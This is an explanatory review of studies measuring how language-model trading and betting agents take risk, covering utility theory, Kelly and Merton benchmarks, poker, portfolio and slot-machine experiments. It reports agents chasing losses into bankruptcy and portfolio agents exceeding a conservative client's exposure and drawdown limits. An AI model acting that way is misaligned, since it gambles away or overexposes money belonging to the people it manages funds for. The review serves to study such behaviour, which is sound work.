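# Risk-taking by language-model agents in simulated trading and portfolio tasks

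## What a trading agent is and what counts as risk

A trading agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose text output is treated by software as an order. The model repeatedly receives a description of its holdings and the market, and it responds with an order such as buying two shares at 15, betting $20, or moving a third of the money into bonds. It carries some memory from one round to the next. In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) surveyed 185 studies and counted 80 systems that issue actual orders or allocations and are tested on how those decisions turn out. Most of the other studies provide components for trading systems, such as forecasting models.

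Some researchers build trading agents to make money. Others test them in experiments that economists first designed for human volunteers, measuring how much the agents stake, what they do after a loss, and what happens to prices when many of them trade together. A much quicker way to measure a model's attitude to risk is to ask it a single question about a gamble with stated odds, but the answer may not predict what the same model does with a portfolio over fifty rounds. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, put such questions to nine recent models and warn that the answers are not guaranteed to carry over to agents.

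### One round of trading

In *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026), 20 copies of one model, or 12 copies each of two models, trade shares for 20 periods. Each agent starts with 100 units of cash and 4 shares. Each period, cash earns 5 per cent interest and a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability. The experimenters buy back every share for 14 at the end. The average dividend is 0.7, and 0.7 divided by 0.05 is 14, so a share's fundamental value, meaning the present value of its expected payments, is 14 in every period.

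The round opens with a text prompt that lists the agent's cash and shares, its recent trades, and the price, trading volume and dividend for each of the last three periods. The model replies in a fixed format. It first writes an analysis of recent prices and a plan. It then forecasts the price for the current period and for two, five and ten periods ahead, earning a small cash bonus for each forecast within 2.5 units of the actual price. Finally, it submits its orders, each with a price limit and a quantity.

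Suppose the agent offers to buy 2 shares at up to 16 each, and an auction combines everyone's orders and sets a single price of 15. The agent pays 30, which leaves it with 70 in cash and 6 shares. Interest adds 3.5 and a high dividend adds 6, so it starts the next round with 79.5 in cash. At a price of 15, shares made up 38 per cent of the agent's wealth before the trade (60 of 160) and 53 per cent after the trade, interest and dividend (90 of 169.5). Agents cannot borrow, and they cannot sell shares they don't own. If an agent's bids add up to more than its cash, the software cancels the lowest ones until the agent can cover the rest. An agent that replies in the wrong format loses its turn.

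Each call to a model starts from nothing, so an agent can react to earlier events, including its losses, only if they are in the prompt. Ouyang and Sui use two private text files, one for plans and one for lessons, which the agent rewrites every round and receives back at the start of the next. According to the body of their paper, the agent writes these notes before it decides, but the reply format in the appendix puts them after the orders, where they cannot influence that round's orders. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) show each agent the price history and its own last two replies. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) give the agent a list of earlier bets with their results and, in some prompts, a count of consecutive losses.

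### Three kinds of task

In a betting game, the experimenter knows the true odds and can calculate exactly what each choice costs on average. Lee and colleagues gave six models $100 each and a slot machine that wins 30 per cent of the time and pays three times the bet. A $10 bet returns 0.3 × $30 = $9 on average, so each spin costs $1, and a player who looks only at the average should stop at once. Their other game offers a safe exit and three gambles: a 10 per cent chance of nine times the stake, a 25 per cent chance of 3.6 times, or a 50 per cent chance of 1.8 times. All three lose 10 per cent on average and differ only in how widely the results spread, so a preference among them cannot be a preference for higher average returns. However, half of the slot-machine conditions leave the 30 per cent figure out of the prompt, so the model has to guess it.

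In a closed market, the agents' own orders set the price. Ouyang and Sui use a closed market adapted partly from *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), in which 20 copies of a model traded for 30 periods with the same fundamental value of 14. Because the experimenters fix that value, any lasting gap between price and value comes from the agents. But nobody can state the correct odds of a price rise, because they depend on what the other agents do next. Paying 18 for a share worth 14 is sensible if somebody will pay 20 next period. Closed markets therefore provide better evidence about groups and prices than about one agent's attitude to risk.

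In Saxena and colleagues' market, six agents only forecast the price. The price is their average forecast plus the mean dividend of 3, all divided by 1.05. If all six forecast 60, the price is 60, which is the fundamental value. If all six forecast 100, the price is about 98. High forecasts alone can therefore create a bubble. Because the agents earn points for accuracy and own no shares, such a bubble doesn't show whether they are willing to bear risk.

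The remaining option is a real market, either live or as a replay of past prices (a backtest). The agent faces the same news, volatility and range of assets as an investor would. But prices follow only one path, so in a rising year it is hard to tell a reckless agent from a clever one. In a replay, the model may also have read about the outcome during training. Of the 80 systems in Xia and colleagues' count, 50 were reported with a chronological data split, 47 with trading costs, and 48 with some control for survivorship, the error of testing only on companies that still exist. Even a careful split does not help if the language model's training text runs past the test dates. Such tests can show whether an agent made money and how volatile its returns were, but they are poor at showing why it took a position.

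### Expected value and risk aversion

Mikaelson and colleagues' basic gamble pays 20 tokens or nothing, each with probability one half. Its expected value, the average payoff weighted by probability, is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 tokens. They set this gamble against sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. The sure amount that a chooser finds exactly as good as the gamble is its certainty equivalent. A risk-neutral chooser has a certainty equivalent of 10, a risk-averse one a lower figure, and a risk-seeking one a higher figure. (For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 they measured 9.49 and call it perfect risk neutrality. The gap from 10 probably comes from the whole-number menu: a chooser who prefers the gamble to 9 sure tokens but takes the sure thing at 10, where the two are equal, switches at around 9.5.)

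Expected value alone is a bad description of how people choose. In the St. Petersburg game a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected value is infinite, yet people offer only modest sums to play. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) uses the game to examine whether language models' modest bids reflect coherent evaluation or only resemble human answers. The standard repair in economics is expected utility: average the usefulness of each outcome instead of its amount, and let usefulness rise more and more slowly with wealth. The most common curve is

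$$u(w) = \frac{w^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma},$$

with the logarithm of $w$ taking its place when γ = 1. The number γ is relative risk aversion, which says how strongly a chooser avoids risk in proportion to wealth; at zero the chooser is risk-neutral. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) uses this framework to compare models' lottery choices with people's.

With γ = 0.5, utility is proportional to the square root of wealth. For an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, the average of √20 and √0 is 2.24, which is the square root of 5, so the certainty equivalent is 5 tokens, half the expected value. This assumes the chooser owns nothing else. If the chooser already has 100 tokens, the possible outcomes are 120 and 100, and the certainty equivalent rises to 9.77. The assumption about wealth is more troubling when γ is inferred from a certainty equivalent. Mikaelson and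 colleagues measured a certainty equivalent of 7.57 for the older GPT-4.1. That implies a γ of about 0.29, or mild risk aversion, if the 20 tokens are all the wealth there is, but about 5.5, or strong risk aversion, if the model already has 100 tokens. A trading agent's prompt states its balance, so anyone who reports a γ for it has to decide which wealth counts.

Mikaelson and colleagues point out that curved utility also does not distinguish a dislike of risk from a lack of use for more money, and they did not try to separate the two. It is not obvious what a lack of use for more money would mean for a program with nothing to buy.

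### Gains, losses and the reference point

In prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people value changes from a reference point rather than total wealth. An investor's reference point is often the purchase price. Losses weigh more than gains of the same size (loss aversion), and each additional dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before.

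Suppose a gain of x counts as √x and a loss of x counts as −2√x, and a share priced at 15 is equally likely to go to 20 or 10. An investor who bought it at 10 can sell now for a gain of 5, which counts as √5 = 2.24, or hold for an even chance of gaining 10 or nothing, which counts as ½√10 = 1.58, so the investor sells. An investor who bought it at 20 can sell for a loss of 5, which counts as −4.47, or hold for an even chance of breaking even or losing 10, which counts as −3.16, so the investor holds. Only the purchase price differs between the two, but the investor with a loss has become risk-seeking. Loss aversion itself shows up when a gamble mixes gains and losses. An even chance of winning 15 or losing 10 has an expected value of +2.5, but the investor refuses it because it counts as 1.94 − 3.16 = −1.22.

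*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) tested this framing on five language models and concluded that "framing" has to include the whole description of the scenario as well as the gain and loss labels. In a game of many rounds, the reference point could be the starting balance, the latest balance or a target the agent set itself, and it can change during the game. Lee and colleagues report that after a loss, models tend to adopt a new reference point in their written reasoning and use it to justify a bolder bet. This interpretation is based on a scan that counts keywords, and no human raters checked the scan's rules.

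### Why many rounds differ from one question

A one-shot lottery question fixes almost everything that can vary in a round of trading, including the agent's wealth. If γ and the odds stay constant, an agent risks the same fraction of its wealth each time, so it bets fewer dollars after a loss. An agent that keeps betting $10 as its balance falls from $100 to $50 has doubled the fraction it risks, from 10% to 20%.

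The agent also sees past outcomes. Spins of Lee and colleagues' slot machine are independent, so when the prompt states the odds, a line reporting four consecutive losses doesn't help predict the next spin, but it is still part of the text that the model continues. In a market, or on a slot machine with hidden odds, the same kind of record is informative, and reacting to it may be reasonable.

When nobody states the odds, the agent must infer them. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) isolated this step by giving 20 models the same pairs of gambles in two forms, once with explicit probabilities and once as a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Conversational models chose very differently in the two forms, while reasoning models, which are trained in mathematical problem-solving, shifted only modestly. Some of any shift is justified because a history can differ from the true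 odds. In the paper's own example, a 70 per cent gamble appears as a history with 15 wins in 20, which is 75 per cent. The models only read the histories, so the gap appears before they get any feedback from bets of their own.

Finally, a trading agent chooses its own stake each round. Losses from even moderate stakes compound. An agent that loses 20 per cent of its balance five times in a row has 33 per cent of its original balance left. In an experiment on one small open model, Lee and colleagues traced most of the bankruptcies to letting the model pick a new stake after a loss, and hardly any to widening the range of permitted stakes.

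Asking a model about its attitude to risk is not a reliable substitute for measuring its behaviour. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models' self-described attitudes were only weakly related to what they did in risk tasks. It cites the same gap in humans, whose results on different behavioural tasks also barely agree with one another.

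### Belief, attitude and error

If an agent sells two of its four shares at 15, the reason cannot be determined from the trade alone. The agent may have forecast a fall in the price, or it may have forecast a rise and cut its exposure anyway, which would be risk aversion. The order may also contradict the agent's own written plan or rest on a misreading of the rules.

Ouyang and Sui record agents' forecasts separately from their orders. To control for belief, they can compare agents that made similar forecasts and see whether something else, such as an earlier purchase price, still affects the order. They also find that agents with higher forecasts buy more, and that this relationship is tighter than surveys find among human investors. They suggest that part of this may be an artefact. The model writes the forecast just before the order in the same reply and continues from it, so asking for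 the forecast may change the order.

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, use a similar method in a portfolio task. The model scores the market's risk from 0 to 100 and then divides its money among assets of low, medium and high volatility. When two models give the same score, Sun and colleagues count the one that holds more of the volatile asset as bolder. This separates misreading risk from accepting it, but not completely, because the score doesn't measure the returns a model expects. A model could rate the market as both dangerous and very profitable.

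Repeating a task exposes random errors but not mistakes that a model makes consistently. When Sun and colleagues grouped portfolio decisions by similar risk scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5's decisions fell into its most common category every time, and Gemini 3 Pro's did so 70 per cent of the time. Statistical fits can include a term for noise, as Ge and colleagues' do, but noise and loss aversion are not always separable. In the share example above, doubling the losses affects both of the losing investor's options equally, so it never changes which is better. When all the options are losses, a strongly loss-averse chooser looks the same as a consistent one, so Ge and colleagues fitted separate consistency terms for gains and losses.

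Noise also biases the results, in a direction that depends on the task. In the slot-machine game with stated odds, the best move is to stop at once, so every mistake looks like an appetite for risk. In Ouyang and Sui's market, a badly formatted reply becomes a round without orders, which looks like caution. The worst case in these experiments is Lee and colleagues' game with the three losing gambles. Many replies from the two GPT models ran out of space before stating a decision, and the software then recorded the last option mentioned. In the full records without a goal-setting prompt, GPT-4o-mini was recorded as choosing the most volatile gamble 45 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1-mini 36 per cent. Among the two models' replies that stated a decision, the figure was about 5 per cent. Lee and colleagues therefore trust only the direction in which the GPT figures move between prompts.

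## Measuring how much capital an agent puts at risk

An agent that keeps 60 per cent of its money in shares may be bold or cautious, depending on how much more the shares are expected to return than cash and how widely their returns vary. Economists have two standard formulas for calculating how much to put at risk given those facts. The Merton share applies to an investor who divides money between a risky asset and a safe one, and the Kelly fraction to a gambler whose bet either wins or loses.

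### The Merton share

Suppose an investor puts a fraction $w$ of wealth into a risky asset and keeps the rest in cash. The asset's expected return exceeds the interest on cash by $\mu$, and its returns have variance $\sigma^2$, the square of their volatility. The portfolio then has an expected excess return of $w\mu$ and a variance of $w^2\sigma^2$. Doubling the stake doubles the expected reward but quadruples the variance, so beyond some point a larger stake makes the investor worse off. For an investor with relative risk aversion γ, the best stake is approximately the one that maximises

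$$w\mu - \frac{\gamma}{2}w^2\sigma^2.$$

The slope of this expression is $\mu - \gamma w\sigma^2$, which reaches zero at

$$w^* = \frac{\mu}{\gamma\sigma^2}.$$

The economist Robert Merton derived this share in 1969 for an investor who trades continuously and without transaction costs in an asset with constant expected return and volatility. No agent task meets those conditions exactly, so the formula is a benchmark, and a small departure from it means little.

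With an excess return of 5 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent (a variance of 0.04), the share is 0.05 / (2 × 0.04) = 62.5 per cent at γ = 2 and 25 per cent at γ = 5. At γ = 1 it is 125 per cent, so the investor borrows an amount equal to a quarter of its wealth. If the software forbids borrowing, every agent with a γ below 1.25 ends up at 100 per cent, so all we can infer about a fully invested agent is that its γ is at most 1.25.

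The formula doesn't include wealth, so an agent with a constant γ should sell a little after a price rise to return to its target share.

### The Kelly fraction

For a bet that wins with probability $p$ and pays $b$ dollars of profit per dollar staked, the Kelly fraction is

$$f^* = p - \frac{1-p}{b}.$$

The Kelly formula gives the stake that makes a balance grow fastest over many bets. If an agent stakes a fraction $f$ of its balance on a bet that returns a profit of $b$ per unit staked, a win multiplies the balance by $1 + bf$ and a loss multiplies it by $1 - f$. The formula chooses the $f$ that maximises the average logarithm of those multipliers.

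Suppose a bet has an even chance of making a profit of twice the stake or losing the stake. The Kelly fraction is 0.5 − 0.5/2 = 25 per cent of the balance. At that stake, a win and a loss together multiply the balance by 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125. At 50 per cent they multiply it by 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the typical balance does not grow, although the average profit per bet is twice as high. At 75 per cent the typical balance shrinks. On Lee and colleagues' slot machine, where $p$ is 0.3 and $b$ is 2, the formula gives −5 per cent, so the best choice is not to bet.

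A chooser with γ = 1 follows Kelly betting. A risk-neutral chooser cares only about the average outcome, so it stakes everything on any favourable bet. The stakes under these two benchmarks can differ greatly, and an instruction to "maximise" a balance doesn't specify which one an agent should follow.

### What to record

The size of an agent's stake is only one aspect of its portfolio's risk. Suppose agents A and B have $100 each. A puts $10 into each of six shares and keeps $40 in cash. B borrows $50 and puts $150 into one share. Every share has a volatility of 30 per cent, and any two shares have a correlation of 0.5. A's shares first fall by 5 per cent and finish 20 per cent above their purchase price. B's share first falls by 20 per cent and finishes 8 per cent above its purchase price. Ignoring interest, both agents make $12.

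| Measure | How to calculate it | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | change in wealth ÷ starting wealth | 12% | 12% |
| Risky share | money in risky assets ÷ own wealth | 60% | 150% |
| Leverage | all holdings, including cash ÷ own wealth | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Volatility | standard deviation of the portfolio's yearly returns | 14% | 45% |
| Concentration | sum of squared weights among the risky holdings | 0.17 | 1 |
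| Maximum drawdown | largest fall from an earlier peak, as a share of that peak | 3% | 30% |

A ranking by return would put the two agents level. Real models can also earn similar returns at different levels of risk. In *PORTBENCH*, Zhao, Chen and Su (2026) had ten models manage portfolios through historical market data. For an investor with a medium tolerance for risk, GLM-5.1 earned 13.1 per cent in 2024 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B earned 12.9 per cent. GLM-5.1's maximum drawdown was 14.2 per cent, compared with 7.8 per cent for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its volatility was 15.9 per cent, compared with 11.9 per cent.

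Each measure misses some of the risk. Concentration measures how evenly capital is spread across assets, but not how much those assets move together. The portfolios in PortBench held 73 assets on average, with weights about as spread out as 48 equal positions. But when Zhao and colleagues equalised the weights within each asset class, keeping the same assets and the same split between classes, estimated volatility fell by 8.5 per cent on average. About three quarters of the difference in variance came from assets in the same class moving together.

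Drawdown depends heavily on the period. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the smallest drawdown of the ten models in 2024 under the medium-risk instructions (6.6 per cent) and the largest in the crash of early 2020 (22.2 per cent). The Sharpe ratio, which divides excess return by volatility, can mislead in a falling market because higher volatility raises a negative ratio. In the 2022 decline, five models had a higher Sharpe ratio when managing money for an aggressive investor than for a conservative one, but four of those five had lower returns and deeper drawdowns with the aggressive investor.

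### Why a high stake is not proof of boldness

The Merton formula uses expected excess return, volatility and risk aversion (γ), and an order reveals none of them. A researcher who looks only at the stake would therefore miss differences in risk aversion between agents. An agent with 62.5 per cent in shares has a γ of 2 if it expects an excess return of 5 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent. The same stake implies a γ of 5 if the agent expects an excess return of 12.5 per cent at the same volatility, and a γ of 8 if it expects a 5 per cent excess return but a volatility of only 10 per cent.

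In the worked example from Ouyang and Sui's market, the agent finished the round with 53 per cent of its wealth in shares, priced at 15. At that price the average dividend yields 4.7 per cent, less than the 5 per cent earned on cash, so a risk-averse agent should hold no shares unless it expects the price to rise.

Price forecasts like those Ouyang and Sui collect supply only part of the missing information, because the formula also needs the volatility the agent expects. A task that states the odds avoids this problem because it leaves the agent's beliefs little room to vary.

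### Betting with stated odds

The Cambridge Gambling Task, a psychological test of decisions under risk, shows players the odds before they bet. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave it to five models and to 120 people in Xi'an, mostly students. A player sees ten boxes of two colours, in a ratio from 6:4 to 9:1, and one box hides a coin. The player bets 5, 25, 50, 75 or 95 per cent of their current points on that box's colour. A correct guess wins the amount staked and a wrong one loses it. The game has 64 rounds in eight phases, each starting at 100 points. The models received their past choices and results in the prompt.

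People staked around 25 per cent at 6:4 and raised their bets as the odds improved. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked about 90 per cent at every ratio. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed above 60 per cent, and GPT-4o generally stayed below 50 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually staked less than 30 per cent, but noticeably more at the best odds. All five models almost always picked the more common colour, while people often didn't at 6:4. The newest of the five models, o4-mini, dates from April 2025 and is about eighteen months old, so these figures don't show how current models would bet.

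The prompt told every player to maximise points, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a risk-neutral player following that instruction would stake 95 per cent every time. They still describe the heaviest bettors as strongly risk-seeking. The Kelly stakes for these even-money bets are much lower, at 20 per cent for 6:4, 40 for 7:3, 60 for 8:2 and 80 for 9:1.

If each of the eight arrangements of colours comes up once in a phase, a player who always stakes the maximum 95 per cent of their balance on the likelier colour turns 100 points into about 2,060 on average. More than nine tenths of that average comes from the 9 per cent of phases in which every guess is right. In nearly two thirds of phases, the player guesses wrong at least twice and finishes with fewer than 20 points. This strategy would be disastrous for an agent managing someone's savings, but in this game it does what the prompt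 asked.

The flat bets in the middle of the range are harder to defend. For an even-money bet, the best stake for a chooser with risk aversion γ satisfies

$$\frac{1+f}{1-f} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\gamma}.$$

A 50 per cent stake implies a γ of about 0.37 at 6:4 and 2 at 9:1, so no single attitude to risk explains staking the same moderate share whatever the odds. GPT-4o came close to this pattern, and it persisted when the researchers changed the temperature (the randomness of the model's output), rescaled the points, moved the game into economic and medical settings, and told the model to play a cautious or a daring character. They ran these 19 variations only on GPT-4o, so the results don't show whether the other models' stakes would change as little.

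The statistical fit in the same study also mixes up belief and attitude. Its formula uses one number for both how often a player picks a colour and the player's estimate of that colour's chance of winning. A model that picks the common colour every time is therefore recorded as overestimating that colour's chances. With the fitted setting for GPT-4o, a true chance of 60 per cent becomes roughly 88 per cent. The researchers conclude that the models distort probabilities, but a model that picked the common colour simply because it is the better guess would produce much the same result.

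### Dearer hands and smaller stacks in poker

Poker adds hidden cards and opponents, so the models can no longer see the odds. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, ran six-player no-limit Texas hold'em with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus. These 2026 models are far newer than those in the gambling task. Each player started with 1,000 chips. The researchers counted how often each model chose to put chips in before the first shared cards were dealt, and how often it raised at that point.

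When six copies of the same model played at a table, GPT-5.4 entered about 45 per cent of hands and raised in about 21 per cent. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek entered between 18 and 23 per cent and raised in 6 to 15 per cent. Claude and MiMo were in between. Each model played 30 blocks of 100 hands, and the differences between models were larger than the variation between blocks.

The researchers then raised the big blind, a forced bet that sets the minimum bet for entering a hand, from 10 chips to 50, 100 and 200, while keeping the starting stack at 1,000. They fitted a straight line through the four levels for each model.

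| Model | Change in entry rate per level (percentage points) | Change in raising rate per level (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.75 | −3.06 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −4.67 | −2.22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −3.91 | −2.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.28 | −3.72 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | −2.18 | −0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.26 | −0.12 |

Over the three steps, Claude's entry rate fell by about 14 points on the fitted line. GPT-5.4 kept entering many hands, but its raising rate fell by about 11 points, roughly half its starting value. Gemini hardly changed.

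In a second test, only one player's stack was reduced, to 500 or 100 chips. Most models entered fewer hands, and MiMo's entries fell the most. GPT-5.4 again kept playing but raised less at 100 chips, and Gemini again changed little. An entry costing 10 chips puts a tenth of a 100-chip stack at stake, compared with a hundredth of a 1,000-chip stack, so a constant γ would suggest some drop in entries. These runs had only ten blocks per condition.

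Rong and colleagues interpret the retreat as caution, but poker players lose chips to forced bets even when they fold. If the small blind stays at half the big blind, a player at the highest level pays an average of 300 chips in forced bets every six hands, nearly a third of the starting stack. A player who folds nearly every hand will therefore slowly lose. An agent that backs off when hands get more expensive may be risk-averse, or it may have overlooked the chips it loses by folding.

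A raise to 20 chips and a raise to 1,000 also count the same in both rates, so the study measures how often a model takes a risk but gives little information about how much of its capital it risks each time. When all six models shared a table, GPT-5.4 won 30.8 per cent of hands and Gemini 8.1 per cent, but the reported average winnings cover only the hands a player won. Without the losses, we can't tell from those figures whether GPT-5.4's looser play was profitable.

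### Returns and drawdowns under different allocation rules

In trading experiments, the size of a position often depends as much on the software as on the model. *TRUSTTRADE* (Li, Gonsalves and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that traded Apple, Google and Nvidia shares in the first quarter of 2024 under "full" and "partial" allocation. The paper doesn't define the two rules precisely, but full allocation seems to commit all the available money to a position and partial allocation seems to permit smaller trades. The models included GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from 2024, and GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Grok-4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 2025.

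Under full allocation, the larger models earned about 30 per cent on average, with maximum drawdowns of about 12 per cent. For GPT-4o-mini and Grok-4, the researchers report that moving to partial allocation cut returns from 29.6 to 12.5 per cent and drawdowns from 12.1 to 5.0 per cent. Both figures fell to roughly two fifths of their earlier level, nearly the same change an investor would see by making the same trades at two fifths of the size. The allocation rule alone could therefore explain the whole effect, with no difference in the models' willingness to bear risk.

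Li, Gonsalves and colleagues also conclude that large models seek high rewards while small models avoid risk. The best evidence for this is GPT-4o-mini, which had much lower returns and drawdowns than the larger models under the same full-allocation rule. But it may have predicted lower returns from the shares and stayed out of the market more often. Gemini 2.5 Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 earned less than 4 per cent with drawdowns below 2.5 per cent, but those results appear alongside the partial-allocation runs, so they can't be fairly compared with the large models' 30 per cent.

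The human benchmark has the same problem. Nineteen students and faculty members at Harvard traded the same shares and had moderate returns and small drawdowns. They could choose to trade 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, so differences between their drawdowns and those of fully invested agents partly reflect different rules. Buying and holding the three shares also produced a high return with a large drawdown, so the boldest agents may have done little more than stay invested in a rising market.

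The TrustTrade system collects reports from several models and keeps the claims on which they agree. Adding this filter raised the average return from about 10 to 26 per cent and the maximum drawdown from about 3 to 8 per cent. Return and drawdown rose almost in proportion, as they would with larger positions. A daily record of the share of capital in risky assets would show whether the filter improved the choice of trades or mainly increased their size.

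### Portfolios for three kinds of investor

PortBench most closely resembles a portfolio manager's job because it gives the model a client with a stated risk tolerance. A conservative client allows at most 40 per cent in equities and cryptocurrency, requires at least 40 per cent in bonds and cash, and tolerates a drawdown of 10 per cent. A balanced client allows at most 65 per cent in equities and cryptocurrency, requires at least 20 per cent in bonds and cash, and tolerates a drawdown of 20 per cent. An aggressive client allows up to 90 per cent in equities and cryptocurrency and tolerates a drawdown of 35 per cent. PortBench tested ten models from 2026, all from Chinese developers, including Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The models chose among 98 assets once a month in 2024 and once a week in three periods of market stress.

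On average, the models took more risk for the aggressive client than for the conservative one. The average share in equities and cryptocurrency was 17.5 percentage points higher, and average volatility in 2024 was 5 points higher, with nine of the ten models showing an increase. But the cap on equities and cryptocurrency was 50 points higher for the aggressive client, so the share rose only about a third as much as the cap. Five of the ten conservative portfolios were more volatile than an equal split among all the assets, which is the same for every client.

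In eleven monthly decisions, nine of the ten models never met both of the conservative client's exposure limits, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash met both twice. The test's design offers a simpler explanation than disregard for instructions. The model works through separate prompts that don't share a memory. It first interprets the market, then marks each asset as a buy, sell or hold, and finally sets the weights. The client's limits appear in the prompts for the first two steps but not the third, where the model can infer the client's caution only from the signals it receives. The failure still matters to anyone who would use such a system, but it doesn't show what these models do when the prompt for setting weights includes the limits.

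All 30 combinations of model and client stayed within the client's drawdown tolerance in 2024, when the market rose. In the stress periods, drawn from 2015–16, 2020 and 2022, every model exceeded the conservative client's 10 per cent limit at least once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's conservative portfolio fell by 17.7 per cent in 2020. Nine models stayed within the balanced client's 20 per cent limit in all three periods, and all ten stayed within the aggressive client's 35 per cent limit. The aggressive result is only weak evidence that the models were obeying the limit, since no aggressive portfolio fell by as much as 20 per cent.

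The aggressive portfolios earned more than the conservative ones for all ten models in the 2020 crash and rebound, but they earned less for nine of the ten in the 2022 decline. Zhao and colleagues also compared each portfolio's Sharpe ratio with that of an equal split. For a given model, the difference between the two ratios varied by 1.84 on average across the four periods but by only 0.71 across the three clients. Some of the variation between periods may come from the switch between monthly and weekly decisions. Even so, a single backtest's returns are a poor guide to how much risk an agent meant to take. The share it put into risky assets is a better guide when recorded together with its forecasts.

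## Measuring how stakes change after wins and losses

After a loss, an agent can stop, bet less, repeat its bet or bet more. An agent with a constant γ would bet less, but human gamblers often behave differently. Some chase their losses, meaning they bet a larger share of their balance after a loss, usually to win the money back. Others take more risk after a win, as if the winnings still belonged to the casino. Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson called this the house-money effect in 1990.

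Lee and colleagues ran gambling experiments to test how language models change their stakes after wins and after losses. They published the experiments in 2025 and heavily revised the paper for NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference.

### The slot machine

The six models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and two small open models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They started each game with $100 and, in every round, either bet or stopped for good. The machine had a 30 per cent chance of paying out three times the bet, so the expected loss was a tenth of the total staked under any betting system. When LLaMA could choose its stakes, it staked $570 and lost about $60 per game on average.

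Every bet was $10 in half the games, and in the other half the model chose any amount from $5 up to its whole balance. Each prompt contained a bare description of the game and up to five extra sentences: an instruction to set itself a target, an instruction to maximise its reward, a hint at a hidden pattern, the threefold payout, and the 30 per cent chance of winning. Using every combination of these sentences gave 32 prompts, and the two betting rules brought the total to 64 conditions. Each model played 50 games per condition, or 3,200 games in all.

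Only a quarter of the prompts state both the payout and the win rate, which a model needs to work out that stopping immediately is best. Under the other prompts, a small bet to see what happens is defensible, but continuing to play becomes harder to defend as losses accumulate.

| Model | Bankrupt, $10 bets | Bankrupt, free stakes | Rounds, $10 bets | Rounds, free stakes | Average bet, free stakes |
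|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 | $23.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 | $10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 | $44.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 | $17.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 | $20.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 | $23.8 |

Much of the difference in bankruptcies follows arithmetically from the size of the bets. A player who bets $10 at a time needs at least ten losing rounds to lose $100, and the chance of losing the first ten in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 per cent. All six models stopped after fewer than ten rounds on average, so they were unlikely to go bankrupt. GPT-4o-mini also declined to bet at all in 38 per cent of its $10 games, compared with 18 per cent of the games in which it could choose its stake.

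Bankruptcy is a poor sign of loss chasing. Of Gemini's 769 bankruptcies when it could choose its stakes, 320 came on a single large first bet. Those bets were reckless, but the model had no earlier loss to chase.

### Three indicators and a mechanical trap

Lee and colleagues therefore measure the bets themselves. Write $r_t$ for the bet in round $t$ divided by the balance just before it. Over a game of $n$ bets, betting aggression is the average share staked, and extreme betting is the fraction of bets that put at least half the balance at risk:

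$$I_{BA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t, \qquad I_{EB} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[r_t \ge 0.5].$$

Loss chasing is the proportional rise in the share from a losing bet to the next one, averaged over the losses that the model followed with another bet. For a loss in round $t$ it is

$$\frac{r_{t+1}-r_t}{r_t}.$$

Suppose a model bets $20 of its $100, loses, bets $40 of the remaining $80 and loses again. Its bets are 20 and 50 per cent of its balance. Betting aggression is 0.35, extreme betting is 0.5, and loss chasing is (0.5 − 0.2)/0.2 = 1.5, a rise of 150 per cent.

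The loss-chasing measure rises after a loss even if the model bets the same amount, because it measures the bet as a share of the remaining balance. A $10 bet is 10 per cent of $100, but after one loss it is 11.1 per cent of $90, a proportional rise of 11 per cent. Lee and colleagues report an average rise after a loss of 10 per cent when stakes are fixed, and this arithmetic accounts for all of that rise. When the model can choose its stakes, they report a rise of 58 per cent.

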